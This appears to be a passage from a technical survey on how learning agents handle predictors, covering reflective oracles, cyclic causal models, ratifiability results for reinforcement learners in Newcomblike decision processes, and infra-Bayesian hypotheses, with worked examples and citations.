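How much the oracle loses depends on how strongly the agent reacts. If the agent says "one" with probability 1 − p/2, the accurate announcement is 2/3, and the oracle can still guess right two times in three. More generally, an accurate announcement exists whenever the agent says "one" with probability g(p) and g has no jumps. The difference g(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

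An agent with a sharp threshold can still make every announcement inaccurate in a single round, for example by saying "one" whenever p is below 0.5 and "zero" otherwise. But over many rounds, a predictor can be calibrated in a slightly weaker sense, even against this agent.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies an idealised predictor of sequences of zeros and ones. The predictor uses a very large class of hypotheses, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and receives each outcome before making the next forecast. Kusum proves that its forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, whatever produces it. The calibration test compares outcomes with forecasts in a chosen range and gives less weight to forecasts near the edges.

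The theorem covers every sequence, including one in which the agent reads each forecast and then chooses the outcome with the lower forecast probability. If the predictor kept giving "one" a probability near 0.3, the agent would say "one" every time, and the frequency of ones after those forecasts would be 1 instead of 0.3. A calibrated predictor must therefore eventually stop making such forecasts. The same argument applies to any forecast clearly above or below 0.5, so the forecasts have to approach 0.5.

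The predictor would still fail a stricter test, because every forecast below 0.5, however close, is followed by "one", and every forecast above 0.5 is followed by "zero". Kusum's test doesn't detect this pattern because its weights change gradually with the forecast. Any given set of weights treats forecasts on either side of 0.5 almost alike once they are close enough to it, and the predictor's forecasts keep getting closer to 0.5.

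### Causal models with loops

An agent might try to learn a graph with arrows from the prediction to the action and from the action to the prediction. These arrows form a loop, so one has to solve several equations together. In a graph without loops, one can solve the equations in order, starting with variables that have no causes in the model. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha and Rathore, 2025) calls a model *solvable* if at least one solution exists and *uniquely solvable* if there is exactly one.

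To compare actions, an agent also needs a unique solution after each intervention. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that a uniquely solvable model can lose this property after an intervention. In one example, a variable x₁ must satisfy x₁² = x₂ − 1. Setting x₂ to 5 leaves two possible values for x₁, 2 and −2, and setting x₂ to 0 leaves none. Models without loops never have this problem, because an intervention deletes arrows, and deleting arrows cannot create a loop.

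*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) describes a class of models, called *simple*, that can contain loops and still imply a single probability distribution. Their arrows also keep an intuitive causal meaning. A model is simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables, as all models without loops are. A prediction loop is simple if the agent ignores the forecast, but not if the agent always obeys or always defies it.

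A CDT agent with this model can easily miss the problem, because it would calculate a definite payoff for each action even if the model as a whole has no solution. The intervention do(A = 1) deletes the equation that makes the action depend on the prediction. Only P = A remains, so the model gives P = 1, and do(A = 0) likewise gives P = 0. An agent that has just heard the forecast "zero" already knows that the forecast isn't "one", but the model implies that it will be "one" if the agent says "one".

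Learning such a graph is also harder than learning one without loops. In *Causal Discovery for Linear Non-Gaussian Models with Disjoint Cycles*, Drton, Garrote-López and colleagues (2025) explain that independencies in the data may no longer be enough to characterise a model once it has loops. Their method covers linear models whose loops don't overlap. According to *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025), observation alone identifies the graph of a linear non-Gaussian model with loops only up to a class of equivalent graphs, and narrowing the class requires interventions.

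*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a more general algorithm, whose proven guarantees assume that the true model is simple. Even under that assumption, some feedback structures cannot be told apart. The assumption also excludes the loops formed by obedient and contrary agents, so a learner using this algorithm would have no guarantee in the cases where the loop matters most.

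Recording when things happen can often remove a loop. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design* mentions that measuring a changing system too rarely can make loops appear. Suppose a predictor announces a forecast at 9:00, the agent acts at 9:05, and the predictor issues a new forecast at 9:10. With a separate variable for each time, every arrow points forward in time. The 9:00 forecast affects the 9:05 action, which affects the 9:10 forecast. The equation P = A then states that the 9:00 forecast was correct, rather than describing a mechanism, and nothing in the graph guarantees that the forecast was correct.

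### Reflective oracles

A loop can also arise without any announcement, when two programs try to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of matching pennies, a game where two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's code and predict each other correctly. If the first chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. The first predicts that and also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads.

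If each program tries to find the answer by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this an infinite regress and, to end it, gives all the players access to the same reflective oracle.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question consists of a threshold and a program that outputs 0 or 1. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with a probability above the threshold, and 0 if the probability is below it. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

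The last rule prevents contradictions. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a program that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Always giving the same answer would make the oracle wrong, because the program would always output the opposite. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, the case in which the oracle may answer at random. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 in 70% of cases.

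Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies these rules for all such questions at once. No ordinary program could replace it, but Kusum notes that some reflective oracles are limit computable. A program can produce approximations to such an oracle that eventually settle on the right values, though there may be no way to tell how close they are at any point.

Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to define CDT agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment. Each agent uses the oracle to find which of its actions has the higher expected utility if the other programs stay the same. These agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 0.5 and knows that the other does the same. Neither can tell which side the other will choose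 this time, because the oracle draws each random answer independently.

A predictor that consulted a reflective oracle would therefore predict a CDT agent perfectly in Newcomb's problem, because such an agent prefers both boxes whatever the forecast and has no reason to randomise. In Armstrong's game, the predictor would be right only half the time if the agent used the oracle to choose its number. This removes the contradiction, but also the near-perfect predictor that CDT agents lose to.

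Reflective oracles can help the learner too. Suppose an agent records each round as two digits, one for its action and one for the predictor's forecast of that action, which the agent learns afterwards. If the predictor is perfect, the two digits always match. Kusum reports an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this pattern. In their counterexample, the first digit of each pair depends on the learner's own predictions, much as an agent's actions depend on what it expects.

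Kusum proves that the version with a reflective oracle does learn the pattern. The probability it gives to the correct second digit approaches 1, even if no computable rule produces the first digits. A similar result holds for rules that state a probability, such as "the forecast repeats the action 99% of the time". The learner can therefore learn how its actions relate to the forecasts without first accurately modeling how it chooses its actions.

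### Perfect prediction in game theory

Some game theorists avoid the contradiction by considering only outcomes that would still happen if everyone foresaw them. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2015), Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy study games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves and never rank two outcomes equally. Each player assumes that earlier players correctly foresaw her move and would have foreseen any other move she might have made.

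In the assurance game, Peter moves first. If he declines to cooperate, both players get 0. If he cooperates, Mary can either cooperate too, which gives them 1 each, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. On the usual analysis, Mary would betray him, so Peter declines.

Fourny and colleagues first rule out the outcome in which Mary betrays Peter. If both players knew in advance that she would, Peter would decline and Mary would never get to move, so the prediction would be false. Peter is left with a choice between 0 if he declines and a certain 1 if he cooperates, so he cooperates, and Mary does too. Fourny and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome would be better for both players.

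Mary's situation resembles that of Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached town. Peter has already cooperated, and she could take 2 by betraying him. Fourny and colleagues argue that she won't, because if she were going to, Peter would have foreseen it and she would not have the choice. They call the relation between her move and Peter's *counterfactual dependence* and don't claim that hers causes his. For random variables, this relation amounts to statistical dependence and has no direction in time.

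*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to games in which the players choose simultaneously. It repeatedly discards outcomes that give a player less than she can guarantee herself whatever the other does. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and pays a lone defector 3 and the other player 0. Defecting guarantees 1, so the first round discards the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. Among the outcomes that remain, cooperating guarantees 2, so the second round discards mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. In some games no outcome survives, so this equilibrium doesn't always exist.

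These equilibria show what players would do if they already believed in perfect prediction. Fourny adds that the belief doesn't have to be true to produce the result, but neither paper explains how an agent would come to hold it through experience. If Mary betrayed Peter even once after he had cooperated, she would have direct evidence against the belief.

### What a model without loops can represent

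A learned graph without loops can represent a prediction made with full knowledge of the action, provided the agent doesn't see the prediction before it acts. The copier and the clairvoyant each require one arrow from the action to the prediction. The onlooker requires an arrow from the action to its memory, which doesn't affect the agent's winnings. If the agent sees the prediction first, the graph can have an arrow from the prediction to the action, but it can't also have one from the action to the prediction, because the two would form a loop.

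Armstrong's ACDT agent avoids this restriction by deleting every arrow into its action before it adds any, so it could add an arrow from its action to a forecast it has already heard. If it ever defied a forecast, its experience would soon be evidence against that arrow.

A graph without loops can also include a predictor that answers questions about the agent's policy, as in the second version of transparent Newcomb. According to MacDermott and colleagues, one can learn such a graph by running the usual randomised trial but assigning agents decision rules instead of actions. An agent experimenting on itself would have to adopt each rule in turn and keep it long enough for the predictor to respond. With two actions, there are four deterministic rules to try if there are two possible observations, and 1,024 if there are ten.

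## What agents that learn the value of actions converge to

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the reward from each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. They have no causal graph in which to add an arrow between their action and a prediction, so their behaviour against a predictor depends on the average rewards they record.

Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a company has its cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which a car has chosen. Careful driving might do better in this experiment. But if every car then drives carefully and people know it, they may cut in front of the cars more often, and trips will take longer than they did in the experiment.

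### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the current state s and the agent's action a determine the probabilities of the next state s′ and the reward. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, these probabilities can also depend on the agent's policy π. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, π), a reward function R(s, a, s′, π) and a discount factor γ. Both functions are defined even for actions that the policy never takes, so the model specifies the reward that an agent that always one-boxes would get from two-boxing.

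Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state, a large prize of 10 and a small prize of 5. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, whichever action the agent then takes. The average reward is 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. The policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, so the best policy always takes one box, although two-boxing gives 5 more under every policy. This can't happen in an ordinary Markov decision process, where an optimal policy only uses actions with the highest value.

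A Newcomblike decision process is *continuous* if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in rewards and transitions. Bell and colleagues think this is often realistic, since even a predictor with the agent's source code might have to estimate the agent's action probabilities by running the code many times. Every continuous process has an optimal policy, but that policy may have to randomise, as it does in Death in Damascus.

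### How the agents learn

The agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following their policy afterwards. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, an agent that takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ updates its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. In Newcomb's problem γ is 0, so an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 that values two-boxing at 8 and receives 15 updates its estimate to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.7.

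The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions based on its estimates. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another. A *softmax* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is the temperature. At high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly, and at low temperatures it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Both kinds of agent usually lower ε or β towards zero over time so that they explore less.

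Neither the estimates nor the action rule refers to the policy. The agent records the reward it received for each action but not how likely it was to take that action at the time.

### Why they can settle only on ratifiable policies

The main theorem applies to agents that satisfy two conditions:

- The probability of taking an action whose estimate is clearly below the highest approaches zero.
- If the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values of the actions under that policy.

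If such an agent's policy converges, it converges to one that is ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. Bell and colleagues show that the second condition holds in continuous processes for agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. The condition holds for three common methods, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA.

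The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that gives positive probability to an action worth less than some alternative. The agent's value estimates become accurate, so it eventually rates this action clearly below the alternative. The probability that it takes this action then approaches zero, which contradicts the assumption.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that converges must therefore converge to always taking both boxes, where it earns 5 a round instead of 10.

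The predictor's accuracy does not change this result. Aryal and colleagues use a predictor that reads the policy with some noise, a large prize of 10 and a small prize of 1. Always one-boxing earns more than always two-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. But two-boxing still pays 1 more than one-boxing under any given policy, so an agent that learns the value of actions would tend toward two-boxing at every accuracy. Their own infra-Bayesian agent chose the better policy, but they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn them.

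An agent that stops exploring is less constrained, because it only has to judge that the actions it still takes are equally good. It may never learn that an action it has abandoned would earn more reward. An agent that started with one-boxing and never tried taking both boxes could keep one-boxing forever. Exploration therefore leads the agent to a worse policy here, although it normally keeps a learner from missing a better option.

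The loss can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. The first action gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)², and the second gives 1 less. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.50. Because the first action always gives the higher reward, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which has an expected reward of −24.

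Some processes have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game with an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Each player receives 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing the first action, always choosing the second, and choosing the first with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner could therefore settle on the second action and earn 1 instead of 2.

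### Agents that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy agent with a small ε always strongly favours one city, so it can't converge.

A softmax agent can choose both cities equally often, but Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" in which it can't converge either. The reward for each of three actions is the probability that the agent chooses the next action in a fixed cycle, plus a term that applies only when all three probabilities are at least 1/4 and is larger for actions the agent already favours. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. But near that policy, any small preference for an action gives that action a higher reward, which strengthens the preference. Bell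 and colleagues prove that a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges, provided that it explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action.

An agent's action frequencies may converge even if its policy doesn't. For example, an agent could alternate forever between long periods of each action and still take each one half the time. Bell and colleagues prove that in problems with a single state, if the frequencies of a nearly greedy agent converge, then every action it takes in a positive fraction of rounds must yield the same reward when the agent always takes that action. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so the limiting frequency of one-boxing must be either 0 or 1.

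The theorems don't exclude a frequency of 1, which could occur as follows. Suppose an ε-greedy agent explores in 1% of rounds, estimates each action's value by its average reward so far, and has mostly taken one box. Its average for one-boxing is about 9.9. When it explores by taking both boxes, the opaque box is usually full and it receives 15. After enough such rewards, it rates two-boxing higher and starts to take both boxes deliberately. The predictor then usually leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent receives 5 and its average for two-boxing falls. Once that average is below 9.9, the agent returns to one-boxing.

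Each deliberate reward of 5 roughly cancels one exploratory reward of 15, so the agent deliberately takes both boxes in only about 1% of rounds. Counting exploratory choices too, it takes one box in about 98% of rounds and earns about 9.9 a round. If it explored less and less but never stopped, the frequency of one-boxing could approach 1 without the policy ever settling. These results are calculated from long-run averages, which don't prove that the cycle would continue, and they depend on how the agent starts. An agent that starts by taking both boxes nearly always finds the opaque box empty when it tries one-boxing, so it has no reason to change.

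### Experiments with softmax and ε-greedy agents

Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on an asymmetric Death in Damascus. Surviving is worth 10, meeting Death in Damascus 0, and meeting Death in Aleppo 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the optimal one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Under this policy, going to either city is worth about 6.7.

They lowered the temperature as n^(−c), where n is the number of rounds and c determines how fast the agent cools. They counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, since an agent that always goes to Aleppo would value it at 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each of a range of values of c, and 510,000 for each of several values between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate changed abruptly. The agents reliably found the mixed policy if they cooled slowly enough. An agent that cools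 too fast may settle on one city before its estimates are accurate.

The other experiment used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs of a softmax agent with temperature 1/log t, where t is the number of rounds played, the probability of playing rock didn't settle. In five runs of an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01, the agent kept switching its favourite move, and it kept each favourite for longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent can converge in this game.

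The only ratifiable policy in this game is to choose the three moves equally often, which earns −3 on average, the lowest result for any policy. An agent that always played rock would always draw and earn 0. The ε-greedy agent draws about 98% of the time during the long periods when it favours one move, so it does much better than an agent that converges to the ratifiable policy.

### When the prediction matches the action

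In these versions of the problem, the predictor knows the policy and draws its own sample from it. If an agent one-boxes with probability 0.99, the forecast matches its action in about 98% of rounds, but the forecast gives no information about which action the agent has drawn in a particular round.

Now suppose the predictor's output always matches the action the agent takes. One-boxing then always gives a reward of 10, and two-boxing always gives a reward of 5. The agent's average rewards for the two kinds of predictor are as follows.

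| Probability of one-boxing | Own sample: one box | Own sample: both boxes | Match: one box | Match: both boxes | Average income with either predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| p | 10p | 10p + 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 + 5p |

Any given policy earns the same average income from both predictors, but the agent divides that income between its actions differently. With the first predictor, taking one box in some rounds also helps to fill the opaque box in rounds when the agent takes both, so the average for two-boxing includes money that the agent earned by usually taking one box. With the second, the opaque box is full only when the agent takes one box, so the agent can tell from the averages for the two actions which one earns more.

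The averages against the matching predictor also don't depend on p. As Bell and colleagues note, this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, and standard learning methods will find the policy of always one-boxing. A near-perfect predictor gives the same result. If its output matches the action with probability q, one-boxing pays 10q and two-boxing pays 5 + 10(1 − q), so the agent learns to one-box when q is above 0.75.

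Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that reads the agent's policy more realistic for AI than one that predicts its action, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly, but anyone with its source code can work out its action probabilities. A learner would still learn to one-box against a predictor that could also predict the program's random numbers.

Earlier experiments also found that ordinary learners don't behave like causal decision theorists. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested a SARSA agent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and random exploration in 10% of rounds, on a robot version of Newcomb's problem and on the prisoner's dilemma. In both, the agent learned the action with the highest expected utility. The paper recommends investigating techniques from causal decision theory for situations where that behaviour is undesirable.

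*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, reaches a similar conclusion for a more general class of learners. When the environment explicitly predicts the agent, these learners' choices generally match EDT's. The paper's criterion of rationality doesn't require learners to randomise optimally, so it doesn't cover the policies that distinguish the two predictors in the table.

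### Whether online learning is causal

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that agents that learn from their own actions normally don't mistake a correlation for an effect. An agent that learns to one-box from its average rewards might seem to have made this mistake. Schulte and Poupart claim that in online learning, where the agent acts in the environment and learns from the results, the probability of a reward given an action equals its probability under an intervention that sets the action.

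They illustrate the claim with a hockey player who shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if he is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. The player and the goalkeeper each have an even chance of being healthy. A coach who can't see the player's health observes that shots from close range score half the time. But if the coach ordered the player to shoot from there regardless of his health, only a quarter of the shots would score. The rates differ because the player's health is a hidden common cause of his decision to shoot and his success.

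The player himself doesn't have this problem because he knows whether he is healthy. If he is healthy and close, a shot scores half the time whether he chooses to take it or is forced to. Schulte and Poupart prove more generally that if one conditions on every direct cause of an action, observing the action and intervening on it give the same probabilities for everything else.

They then argue that an online learner meets this requirement because it is "transparent to itself". It chooses its actions based on its own observations and beliefs, so it has access to everything that causes those actions. Therefore, no unobserved variable can affect both its exploratory actions and its rewards.

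Whether a predictor breaks this premise depends on what it bases its forecast on. The table below compares the average rewards an agent records under a fixed policy with the averages it would get if someone intervened on its action without changing its policy or random numbers.

| The prediction depends on | Recorded: one box | Recorded: both boxes | Intervention: one box | Intervention: both boxes |
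|---|---|---|---|---|
| the policy | 10p | 10p + 5 | 10p | 10p + 5 |
| the policy and the agent's random numbers | 10 | 5 | 10p | 10p + 5 |
| the action itself | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A predictor that knows the agent's random numbers breaks the premise that nothing unobserved affects both exploratory actions and rewards. The random numbers determine both the agent's action and whether the predictor fills the box, but the agent doesn't normally treat them as observations. The agent's average rewards therefore favour one-boxing, while intervening on the action would favour two-boxing. Recording the random numbers would restore the premise, but the agent could then no longer compare its actions. With a fixed policy, a given random number always leads to the same action, so the agent would never see the other action's reward for that number.

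When the predictor knows only the policy, the recorded averages match the interventional ones, as Schulte and Poupart claim. The agent correctly learns the average reward each action would give under its present policy. But the predictor breaks their assumption that the reward depends only on the state and the action, in a fixed way. The agent goes wrong when it changes its policy to favour the better action and expects the averages to stay the same.

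The same predictor also makes the first premise false while the agent's policy is still changing. The agent's averages then combine rounds played under different policies, and the policy affects both its actions and the contents of the box. The ε-greedy agent keeps returning to one-boxing only because its average for two-boxing combines rewards of about 15 from periods when it usually took one box with rewards of about 5 from periods when it usually took both. If the agent recorded its policy in each round and compared only rounds with the same policy, it would find that two-boxing always yields 5 more. Acting on this would cut its average reward from about 9.9 a round to about 5.

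### Stable and optimal policies

Researchers have continued to study environments that respond to the policy, mainly under the name *performative reinforcement learning*. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it, a condition very close to ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, the only stable policy is to take both boxes.

Earlier convergence results in this field require the environment to change only gradually with the policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) drops this requirement by letting the agent draw a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode, with the environment responding to the policy drawn. Mandal proves that a learning method that shifts probability towards actions with better past results approaches local stability in any such environment, even one that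 reacts abruptly. The remaining gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

Local stability measures the gain from changing actions in the states that the agent's current policies visit, weighted by how often they visit them. Global stability also includes the other states that a new policy would reach. Mandal gives an example in which a chain of states leads to a good or a bad final state. A mixture of policies can be perfectly stable locally in that example, but no mixture comes close to global stability. Newcomb's problem has only one state, so the two notions coincide. The agent there could gain 5 times its average probability of one-boxing by switching to two-boxing, and that gain is zero only if it never one-boxes, so mixing policies doesn't help.

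In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the policy with the highest income instead of a stable one. Their method deploys slightly different policies, measures what each earns and moves towards the better ones. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with probability 0.5 earns 7.5 a round and one-boxing with probability 0.6 earns 8, so the agent would become more likely to one-box. Under a fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so a method that compared the two actions that way would make the agent more likely to two-box.

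Chen and Huang prove that their method reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and a bonus for randomising outweighs the environment's response to the policy. The last condition is hard to meet with a predictor, which responds strongly to the policy. With Newcomb payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bonus would have to be so large that the policy with the best total score would take one box only slightly more than half the time. But an agent could learn to take one box every time without the bonus if it compared the incomes of whole policies, because average income rises steadily with the probability of one-boxing.

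## Learning that the environment depends on the policy

An agent that only compares the average rewards of its actions cannot represent a predictor that responds to its policy. It might do better if it had hypotheses about how its environment responds to its policy. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that decision theorists are wrong to take the agent's model as given, and that much of the difficulty of Newcomb's problem disappears once the agent has to learn the model.

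One of her examples is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every program that takes an agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards programs whose outputs don't match its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs, looking many rounds ahead. No computer could run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant consider it a good theoretical model of an agent that is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game.

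Kosoy claims that AIXI would learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because in its best model one-boxing makes the money appear. AIXI would then reason like a CDT agent, but it would have learned this causal link from its winnings rather than from physics.

### What the claim about AIXI assumes

The claim requires AIXI's hypotheses to include a suitable program. No program could fully describe a predictor that worked by running AIXI, because that predictor would be uncomputable. But AIXI only needs a program that gives the right payoffs, and the short rule "the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box" does so whenever the prediction matches the action.

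Suppose this rule is 100 bits longer than a program in which the box's contents don't depend on the action. If the agent makes each choice equally often, the second program needs about one extra bit per round to record whether the box was full, so each round doubles the odds in favour of the rule. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing looks better once the rule's probability exceeds 0.001, which takes 91 rounds.

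AIXI also has to try both actions, but it doesn't explore at random. It takes an action that looks worse only if what it might learn is worth the reward it expects to give up. Suppose it has always taken both boxes and received $1,000. Two programs fit this record, one in which taking one box pays nothing and one in which it pays $1 million. If the second program is 10 bits longer, trying one box is worthwhile when AIXI counts rewards from at least two rounds, including the current one. If it is 20 bits longer, AIXI must count rewards from at least 1,050 rounds. The difference in length depends on the programming language, so a sufficiently short-sighted AIXI with an unfavourable language would never find out whether taking one box pays more.

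Kosoy made the broader claim, in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated problem. This is too broad if the predictor reads the policy and draws its own sample from it, because the ratifiability theorem of Bell and colleagues then rules out convergence to one-boxing for many standard learners. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI doesn't randomise, so a predictor that knows its policy also knows its action.

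AIXI has more difficulty when the agent sees something before it chooses. Its programs calculate each observation from earlier actions, so none can represent a letter that arrives because of how the agent will answer it. Kosoy therefore thinks that ordinary reinforcement learning guarantees little in XOR blackmail, where the environment contains a predictor more complex than the agent.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

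Kosoy discussed the general problem on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent is part of the world it is trying to learn about, so its hypotheses can't include a complete model of that world. The same is true if the world contains a computer big enough to simulate the agent.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that grew out of Kosoy's research, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to them. The agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected result across the set. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she compares this to imagining an adversary who picks the distribution.

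Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round for reasons the agent doesn't know. The agent plays the second machine because its worst case is better, 0.4 rather than 0.3. It keeps playing it even if the first machine pays more for a long time, because under its hypothesis the first machine could get worse at any moment.

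An agent with only this hypothesis learns nothing useful. To learn, it needs several hypotheses, some more specific than others, and a prior over them. According to Kosoy, if one of these hypotheses is true and guarantees a certain average payoff, the agent's average payoff will eventually be at least that high, provided its prior is learnable. An early mistake that does permanent damage can make a prior unlearnable.

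She applies this to XOR blackmail. Suppose termites appear in 1% of rounds and cost $1 million. One true hypothesis is that termites have a 1% chance whether or not a letter arrives and whether or not the agent pays. It doesn't specify how often letters arrive. Under this hypothesis, the agent can guarantee an average loss of at most $10,000 a round by refusing to pay.

Under a rival hypothesis, there will be no termites if the agent pays. This also fits everything the agent sees, since nobody who pays after a letter has termites. But the hypothesis leaves open whether a letter will arrive, so in the worst case no letter comes and the house has termites. It guarantees only that the agent loses no more than $1 million, which is too weak to affect what the agent ends up doing.

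### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose an agent is about to see a green or a red light. Green pays 1 immediately. After red, the agent can take 0.3 or make a bet that pays 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The agent's hypothesis contains two distributions:

- A: the light is green 80% of the time, and the bet always loses after red.
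- B: the light is always red, and the bet wins half the time.

| | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the light: plan to bet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Before the light: plan to take 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After red, ordinary updating: bet | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After red, ordinary updating: take 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After red, infra-Bayesian updating: bet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
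| After red, infra-Bayesian updating: take 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Before it sees the light, the agent plans to bet. If it then updates each distribution in the ordinary way, it forgets that under A it would probably have seen a green light and received 1. Betting now looks terrible under A, so the agent decides not to bet.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by adding the value of the excluded branches to each distribution. In the notation that Aryal and colleagues use, each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is a fixed amount. The pair assigns the value λE[f] + b to a return f, with the expectation taken under μ. An observation L changes the pair as follows:

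(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and g is the return of a whole history. After a red light, A keeps only the 0.2 probability it gave to red, but its fixed amount rises from 0 to 0.8. The last step rescales all the values without changing their order. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

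### Treating a wrong prediction as a contradiction

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes how to write down a hypothesis about a perfect predictor. Each state of the environment contains a predicted policy and the observations so far. At the start of each round, the predicted policy could be anything. If the agent acts as predicted, the rules of the problem determine what it sees next. If it doesn't, the state is contradictory, and its probability disappears instead of moving to another state.

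The agent tries to minimise its loss, which lies between 0 and 1. Probability that has disappeared adds nothing to the loss, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result. An adversary trying to maximise the agent's loss therefore has no reason to choose a prediction that the agent will prove wrong.

In Newcomb's problem, let a payoff of $1 million be a loss of 0 and a payoff of $1,000 a loss of 1. The expected losses are as follows.

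| Agent's policy | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

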